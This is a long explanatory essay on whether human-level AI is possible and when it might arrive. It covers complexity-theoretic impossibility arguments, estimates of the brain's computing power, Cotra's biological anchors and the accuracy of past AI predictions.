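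The question is whether any method can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no such method exists.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing, and you have to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to solve it would also give fast ways to solve a huge family of other problems, including 3-SAT, the party-planning problem.

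The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for learning human behaviour.
2. Give it the strings and labels from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
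5. This would almost always give the right answer quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Dr. Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it properly. They add that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because any fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole mind.

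The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem is in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof uses it on labels that can follow any pattern a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is much more regular than those patterns can be. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people usually finish their sentences with real words. A method that learns human behaviour may therefore fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, just as someone who learns languages easily may not be able to crack every cipher.

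Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. If you replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the mathematics stays the same. Yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above a certain level, which is easy to learn.

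Van Rooij and colleagues show that *some* patterns are intractable to learn, which computer scientists already knew, but they don't show that human behaviour is one of them. The party-planning problem shows why the difference matters. It is NP-hard when rules can mention three people, but a computer can solve it quickly if no rule mentions more than two. So even though party planning is hard in general, you have to look at the rules for your own party to know whether it will be hard to plan.

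They could reply that human thought is general enough that it may include patterns as hard as any. For example, a person can encrypt a letter by hand, and nobody without the key can predict the result. But that includes other people, so it would be strange to require a human-level machine to predict it. Guerzhoy adds that people have small working memories and may not be able to carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads.

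A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour and would have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet was good at photographs partly because it looked for the same shapes in every part of a picture. Children learn to talk and act like people from relatively few examples, which suggests that a suitable bias exists for human behaviour. Evolution may have given them that bias, so their success doesn't show that engineers can find it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn.

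Language models also make the conclusion hard to accept as it stands. Training them is close to Dr. Ingenia's task, where the text so far is the situation and the next fragment is the behaviour. If there are 100,000 possible fragments, a random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries, and language models are right far more often. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how the work grows as situations get more complicated without limit. For the same reason, we can't use the theorem to predict what AI will be able to do in the next few decades.

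Human-level machine intelligence doesn't require a machine to behave like a person. A program that prepares tax returns, for example, should not make the mistakes a tired accountant makes. Even if someone proved that machines can't imitate people, machines might still be able to do all the work people do.

### After the October 2026 results

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't undermine the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) identifies the assumptions behind arguments of this kind as P ≠ NP and NP ⊄ BPP. P ≠ NP means that some problems whose answers a computer can check quickly cannot be solved quickly. NP ⊄ BPP means that this is true even for methods that can make random choices and are occasionally wrong. Both assumptions are much weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also required the number of steps needed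 to solve 3-SAT to grow exponentially. The new algorithms need fewer steps than that, but the number still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so they refute neither assumption.

The results do weaken any claim about *how* intractable the learning problem is. Van Rooij and colleagues write that learning human behaviour would take "astronomical" resources, but NP-hardness alone doesn't imply exponential growth. Other results about learning depended directly on the refuted hypothesis. For example, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), published three months before the refutation, now needs a different assumption to support its conclusion.

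The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, which is still unproved, and it would fail completely if that assumption were false. Practical progress doesn't have to wait for an answer, because computers can often solve the cases people care about even when the worst cases are intractable. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

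Guerzhoy also thinks intractability is hard to reconcile with the view that people are purely physical. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced human beings. If no physical process could feasibly do this, either P equals NP or something extraordinarily unlikely happened. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that no feasible process could produce a human-level mind, but it doesn't directly refute van Rooij and colleagues, since evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour.

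### Is intelligence computable?

Denning and Lewis go further and suggest that human intelligence is not computable. They rank machines on seven levels according to what they can learn. The lowest is simple automation, such as a thermostat. Above it come programs that follow rules, networks that learn from labelled examples, systems that learn without a trainer, and groups of interacting agents. Level 5 is a machine that is creative on its own, and level 6 is one that thinks, understands and is conscious. In 2019 Denning and Lewis thought nobody had built a machine at the top two levels.

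They gave several reasons to doubt that anyone would build a machine that matches the human mind. Experts can't reduce their knowledge to rules. Consciousness seems to arise from the structure of the brain. Creativity depends on other people's judgements, and much of what we think we know is really spread across the people around us.

These are reasons to think the task is hard, but they don't show that intelligence is uncomputable. A problem is uncomputable if no algorithm, however slow, can solve every case. In 1936 Turing proved that deciding whether any given program will ever stop is uncomputable, by showing that an algorithm for it would lead to a contradiction. American Scientist offers no comparable proof about intelligence. There is also no evidence that people can solve Turing's problem, so it doesn't distinguish them from machines.

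The social argument is the most interesting, because a new nurse learns a lot from colleagues that no textbook contains. But a machine can also take part in conversations and work with people. Even if intelligence depends on a community, that doesn't show that machines could never benefit from one, and it is a reason to give them access.

The missing levels are also weaker evidence than they once were. Denning and Lewis doubted that a machine could be creative without a human team. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may not count as creative under every definition, but the systems that produced it are hard to place on the same level as a network that labels photographs.

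### Three meanings of "possible"

A human-level machine is possible in principle if the laws of nature allow one of any kind, whether a digital computer, a quantum device or an artificial brain grown from living cells. Human beings are strong evidence that such a machine is possible, because they are physical systems with human-level intelligence. The main way to reject this conclusion is to hold that human intelligence depends partly on something non-physical that no machine could reproduce.

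The claim that a digital computer could match the human mind is stronger than the claim that some machine could, because it requires ordinary computation to reproduce whatever the brain does. Penrose denied that computation can do this. He could be right even if some other kind of machine could match a person. But his argument depends on both a flawless human grasp of mathematics and undiscovered physics, and there is little evidence for either. Digital computers are probably enough, though they might need far more time or energy than a brain.

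It is a much stronger claim still that developers could build human-level AI with current methods, by training large neural networks much as they do today and connecting them to tools. The physical argument doesn't support this claim, because someone could emulate a brain without using any of today's training methods. Guerzhoy found that many arguments against language models are about current methods, even when they seem to be about what computers can do at all. LeCun, for example, argues that human-level AI needs an internal model of how the world works. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the question is whether it can learn one from the available data.

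Experiments can help answer that, but a failure would not settle the other two questions. If language models never learn to keep improving from experience, developers may need a different method. An emulated brain would not have this problem, because its simulated connections would change with experience as real ones do.

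## How much computing power would it take?

Matching a human brain would probably take about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second (a one followed by 15 zeros), and a single advanced AI chip can already do that many. The estimate could easily be a hundred times too high or too low, but the largest data centres have enough computing power either way. The computing power needed to train a human-level machine is much harder to estimate.

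The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that may have decimal points. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, while total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as a training run.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain by starting from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that the retina detects edges and movement in about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each point, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

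The last step is the weakest, because the rest of the brain may work quite differently from the retina. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gave such estimates less weight for that reason. Some recent models of retinal cells also need more computing power than Moravec's method suggests.

Carlsmith preferred to count the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals. Most neurons are quiet most of the time, so an average synapse carries a signal somewhere between once a second and once every ten seconds. Suppose a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. The lowest and highest estimates are then:

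10^14 synapses × 0.1 signals a second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP per second

10^15 synapses × 1 signal a second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP per second

The biggest uncertainty is what a synapse does when a signal arrives. In an artificial network, the computer multiplies the signal by a weight and adds the result to a total, which takes two FLOP. In a brain, the effect can also depend on how recently the synapse was last active and where it sits on the receiving neuron. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough. But he warned that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the more than 30 experts he consulted were not a representative sample.

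Simulating neurons in detail takes far more computing power. A program might divide each of the brain's 86 billion neurons into 1,000 pieces and update each piece 10,000 times a second. At 1,000 FLOP per update, that comes to about 10^21 FLOP per second. In a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10^18 for a model of when each neuron fires and 10^22 for a model of the electrical activity inside it. Much of this detail may be unnecessary, since a pocket calculator does long division as well as a person without simulating neurons.

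Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith didn't consider this argument conclusive, but he put the chance at under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second.

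These are all estimates of what would be enough. A program that works differently from a brain might need much less.

### A brain, a chip and a data centre

In 1998, Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. He was about right, going by his own estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2020, a V100 chip cost about $10,000 and could do roughly 10^14 FLOP per second.

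Chips have improved a lot since then. NVIDIA's figures for 40,000 of its Rubin chips work out to 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second each when numbers are stored in 16 bits, and 1.75 × 10^16 when they are stored less precisely, in 8 bits.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures data centres by the number of NVIDIA's older H100 chips that would match their computing power. It projected that Colossus 2, run by SpaceXAI, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, so the site could do about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

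| FLOP per second to match one brain | Brains per Rubin chip | Brains per Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith's low figure) | 1,750 | 220 million |
| 10^15 (his central figure) | 17 | 2.2 million |
| 10^17 (his high figure) | about a sixth | 22,000 |
| 10^21 (his unlikely extreme) | almost none | 2 |

These are peak speeds, and real programs run slower because chips spend time waiting for data. Memory can also run out before computing power does. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much, so his program had to work out the brain's wiring again at every step.

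The brain is still far more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of Colossus 2's computing equipment at about 946 megawatts. Divided among 2.2 million brains, that is 430 watts each, over 20 times what a real brain uses.

### The lifetime calculation

A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, it has done about 10^24 FLOP by that age. Colossus 2 could do the same number at full speed in less than eight minutes.

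Google's language model PaLM passed that total in 2022, when its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It was good for its day but clearly not the equal of a 30-year-old. GPT-4 wasn't either a year later, though its training probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

One possible explanation is that the brain estimate is too low. At 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and even GPT-5 probably took only about half that to train. That would remove much of the puzzle. But at the bottom of his range, a lifetime comes to only 10^22 FLOP, which makes the puzzle worse.

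Current training methods may also get less out of each operation than the brain does. PaLM trained on about 780 billion fragments of text and used around 3 × 10^12 FLOP on each. Over 20 years, a brain working at 10^15 FLOP per second does about 3 × 10^15 FLOP for each of the 220 million words a person hears and reads, a thousand times as much. Most of that computing goes to other things, such as seeing and moving. Still, two learners can use the same total amount of computing very differently, and the brain is much better at learning from little data.

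The lifetime calculation may underestimate the computing power needed, because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped how a newborn's brain is wired. Language models have a head start too, since they train on text that records what people have already worked out.

Weak learning methods probably explain a large part of the gap. For example, if a model's weights stay fixed after training, a bigger training run doesn't help it remember later events. But we can't say precisely how much of the gap is due to learning methods without knowing how the brain learns.

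### Cotra's biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how the funder Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her report became the best-known attempt to estimate a date by comparing computers with the brain. It forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning a model whose many running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

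Epoch AI explains the method in a summary of the report. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computing it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology, called anchors.
2. Give each anchor a weight according to how plausible it is.
3. Project how much computing a developer will be able to afford each year.
4. Work out the chance that the affordable amount has reached the required amount.

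Training needs its own estimate because it takes far more computation than running the finished model. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

The lifetime anchor starts from a calculation like the one above. Cotra raised the estimate to 10^28 FLOP, partly because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Without an increase, the estimate would have implied a substantial chance that training would take no more computation than it did for AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game *StarCraft II*.

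The three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computing as a brain while taking in the same amount of information. They differ in how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model has helped, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. For a model that predicts the next word, the result is immediate, while for one learning to run a company, it might take months. The short horizon goes up to 17 minutes, the medium one up to 12 days and the long one up to 32 years. Training with a horizon a thousand times as long takes a thousand times as much computing.

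The genome anchor assumes that the model has as many weights as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor counts all the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons. To estimate this, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with the brainpower of a nematode, a tiny worm.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Time on Colossus 2 at full speed |
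|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 53 days |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 1,500 years |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 15,000 years |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 440,000 years |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 150 million years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 1.5 trillion years |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The times in the table assume 2020 methods, and better methods would shorten them.

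For the third step, Cotra combined three trends. She expected better algorithms to halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years, and the price of computing power to halve about every two and a half years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Other reasonable assumptions gave very different answers. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her estimates for 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive assumptions.

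In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate to 2040. One reason was that AI might transform the world soon after it could automate AI research, even if it couldn't yet do most other jobs. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called full automation much more likely within three to five years.

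### What happened to the trends

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's assumptions with later data. She was close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her largest error was on algorithms, which she expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.

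Cotra had said she spent less time on this trend than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition networks, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal nobody has reached. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have had algorithms becoming only about 1.7 times as efficient each year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain.

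According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective computing power, the amount of computing multiplied by its efficiency, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective computing power by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate affects the date. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34, or 300 billion times as much. Growth of 3.6 times a year would reach the anchor by about 2041, or later if growth slowed, as Cotra expected. Growth of 10.7 times a year would reach it by 2031. John Crox did a fuller calculation with a later model based on Cotra's and got 2030.

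With the corrected inputs, 2030 is when developers could afford the amount of computing that, by one guess, transformative AI would need. That guess remains untested, so transformative AI won't necessarily arrive that year.

### Do the anchors mean anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole method in 2021. He argued that we can't use comparisons with the brain to predict when someone will find the right algorithm, and that a new discovery could make the calculations irrelevant. Similarly, nobody in 1850 could have used a bird's energy consumption to predict when the first aeroplane would fly.

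The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar problem in a 1998 debate with Moravec, who thought computing power determined how fast AI advanced. If that were so, Hanson asked, could we speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others (Moravec and Hanson, 1998)? Few people would expect that to work, because progress also depends on people working out what to run on the computers.

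Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions about how AI would develop that Cotra hadn't made. He saw her estimate of when training would become affordable as one source of evidence about when AI would arrive, and thought people could reasonably expect it to arrive sooner by another route.

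The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the anchors are any good. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* points out that averaging guesses works only if the guesses are roughly right to begin with. If you multiply five numbers and each is off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is usually off by less than a factor of five. If one number has nothing to do with the question, careful work on the other four won't help. The post's example is the evolution anchor, which consists almost entirely of computation by nematodes. That computation probably has little bearing on how humans became intelligent.

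Alexander replies that the extreme anchors hardly affect the result. The highest and lowest cancel out, and keeping only the anchor that assumes a human-sized brain and a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. This shows that including the nematodes made little difference, but not that the remaining anchor is right.

They also disagree about whether the discovery Yudkowsky expected has already happened. Since 2024, developers have made models much better by letting them reason for longer before answering. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computing to train as GPT-4, while each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. The *Contra* post counts longer reasoning as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Alexander considers it too small, and notes that progress has mostly followed measurable trends in computing and efficiency, as Cotra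 assumed. Yudkowsky was probably right to expect AI well before 2050, but so far it has come mainly from the approach Cotra was modelling.

Some newer forecasts use measurements of current AI instead of comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project originally estimated the computing needed for an automated coder by extrapolating from the length of programming tasks that AI could already do. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. These measurements could mislead too, but researchers can check them every few months.

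### What hardware can show

A shortage of computing power can rule out human-level machine intelligence at a given date. In 1998 the fastest supercomputer could do about 10^12 FLOP per second. If matching a brain takes at least 10^15, nobody could have built a machine that did so at human speed that year, however good their software was. But this argument works only if 10^15 is a minimum, and Carlsmith estimated how much would be enough. A better algorithm than the brain's might have needed less.

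Having plenty of computing power doesn't let us predict when a human-level machine will arrive. It makes experiments cheaper, so researchers can try more ideas, but they still have to find one that works. PaLM's developers had more computing power than the lifetime calculation requires, but they didn't know how to use it to produce an adult's abilities.

Spare hardware matters more once someone knows how to build a human-level machine intelligence. If a suitable program needed 10^15 FLOP per second and fitted into the available memory, its developer wouldn't have to wait for faster chips. A site the size of Colossus 2 could run up to two million copies straight away.

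## How accurate have past predictions been?

Most past predictions of human-level AI have been wrong, and people have erred in both directions. The founders of the field expected it decades too soon. Sceptics and professional forecasters later expected AI to take much longer than it did to win at Go, hold a conversation and reach gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad. Some forecasts of the next year or two have been more accurate, but nobody has a track record on human-level AI itself.

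### The early optimists

American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a sceptical essay, includes several of the best-known predictions. Despite its date, it describes the AI of about 2000.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, an average interrogator "will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying the machine | About 2000 | About 25 years late |
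| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | "Within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | 30 years late |
| Simon, 1965 | "Machines will be capable of doing any work that a man can do" | 1985 | Not yet |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | 1990s | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 | "A machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 | Missed |
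| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Missed |

Turing thought of the problem as a large but ordinary programming job. He estimated that a billion bits of storage would be enough and that sixty people could write the program in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. A language model with a trillion weights takes up about 16,000 times as much space, and nobody wrote its weights by hand. Turing also suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it, which is closer to what eventually worked.

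In 2000 no program came close to Turing's standard. An American Heritage essayist who had judged a yearly contest based on Turing's imitation game always knew after a couple of questions whether he was talking to a person. When he asked one program how it felt about declawing cats, it eventually told him that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

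Simon and Minsky generalised from toy problems. By 1957 Newell and Simon had a program that could prove theorems from a logic textbook, and about a decade later Terry Winograd's program at MIT could move coloured blocks on a screen in response to English commands. But a world of blocks has few objects and possible actions. A program that chooses from four moves and plans five steps ahead has 1,024 sequences to check. With 30 moves and 20 steps, there are about 3 × 10^29. Larger problems also require knowledge that toy problems don't. By the 1970s researchers had found that they couldn't make a computer understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old could.

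Minsky's 1970 prediction appeared in *Life* magazine, and he later said the journalist had misquoted him. He had little defence for his 1967 prediction. By 1982 he was calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken.

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, based his prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The hardware arrived, but it wasn't enough on its own. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. That range could still prove correct, although people usually quote only his thirty-year prediction.

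### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. They used 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range and the median expert's estimate if the source was a survey. If the prediction was for partial or superhuman AI, he used its date unchanged.

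Of the 95 dates, 34 (36%) were 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory fit the predictions poorly, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifetime.

They reported that experts and amateurs made almost identical predictions, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then compared four groups:

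| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, though some are very small. AGI researchers may be optimistic because of what they know, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. We can't tell from the table which group is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates haven't passed.

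The collection shows that we shouldn't trust one person's predicted date very much. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common, so most of their predictions must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that the predictions could still be informative when taken together. It treats the similarity between old and new predictions as weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding much to events.

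But the joke doesn't show that a forecast made today is wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, everyone who said "twenty years" in 2015 will have been right, even though people who said the same in 1970 were wrong. Published predictions also overrepresent people with something exciting to say. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and the collection appears to count his whole survey as one prediction.

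Armstrong and Sotala gave a better reason to distrust experts. People become good at predicting when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicted human-level AI in 1970 might never have found out. Forecasters can now check their expectations about particular AI abilities every few months, which Minsky could not do, but they still get no feedback on when human-level AI will arrive.

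They also distinguished progress that needs hard work, which is fairly predictable, from progress that needs a new insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of such an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably wasn't about to arrive and which came 14 years later. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined several well-known cases and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

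### Sceptics were wrong too

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. But IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. Simon had made a related mistake in seeing chess as a step towards general intelligence.

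Some doubters got the timing right. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won.

Go has about 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did so 19 years later. A program that searched as Deep Blue did might well have needed another century of improvements in chips, but AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned which moves were worth considering.

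The American Heritage essay made a similar mistake about language. It called a machine that could hold a true conversation an "ever-receding dream", partly because the neural networks of the time had only thousands of artificial neurons. It also gave an early version of the view that computers seem smart because they "remember perfectly and recall instantly". The essay described the programs of 2000 correctly but expected too little from larger networks.

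In January 2022, Yann LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves a cup sitting on it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations. LeCun had wrongly assumed that a model can't use other text to work out facts that people find too obvious to write down.

The psychologist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he says the essay was about the limits of just making models bigger, and he credits much of the recent progress to added tools such as code interpreters. That may be a fair defence of his technical argument, but anyone who took the title as a forecast of what AI products would be able to do was badly misled.

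### The 2022 forecasting tournament

These sceptics gave no probabilities, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. Predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are easier to grade. As Hadshar describes, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments) spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. They stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

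The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of the 38 were about AI milestones, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
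| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached the olympiad standard in July 2025. An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, but four such surprises together are harder to excuse. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models led to all four results, so they weren't independent, and it is probably fairer to call this one large mistake than four separate ones.

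The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule.

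Hadshar quotes notes in which the teams explained their reasoning. Some members extrapolated from the latest language models, while others pointed out that optimistic predictions about AI had been failing for 75 years. The second group may have given too much weight to past failures such as Simon's and Minsky's.

The tournament's longer-range forecasts can't be checked yet. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, for a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn a difficult video game. The experts' median was 2046. The wording of a question also made a big difference. Superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, but in a later survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, they gave only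 a 13% chance of it by 2070.

### A million-dollar problem

Experts were still underestimating AI's progress in mathematics in 2025. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), they gave about a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each solution, had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

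Seventeen months later he called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had not expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime.

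The low forecast for 2027 will probably score well. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. A forecast can therefore score well because the forecaster read the rules carefully, yet mislead people who see it quoted about what AI can do.

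### Grading *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the better records among people who expect AI to advance quickly. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it largely right up to early 2025, with a few misses. American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first wins against people at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't come.

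His next scenario, *AI 2027*, was more ambitious. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI automating its own research and becoming superhuman during 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

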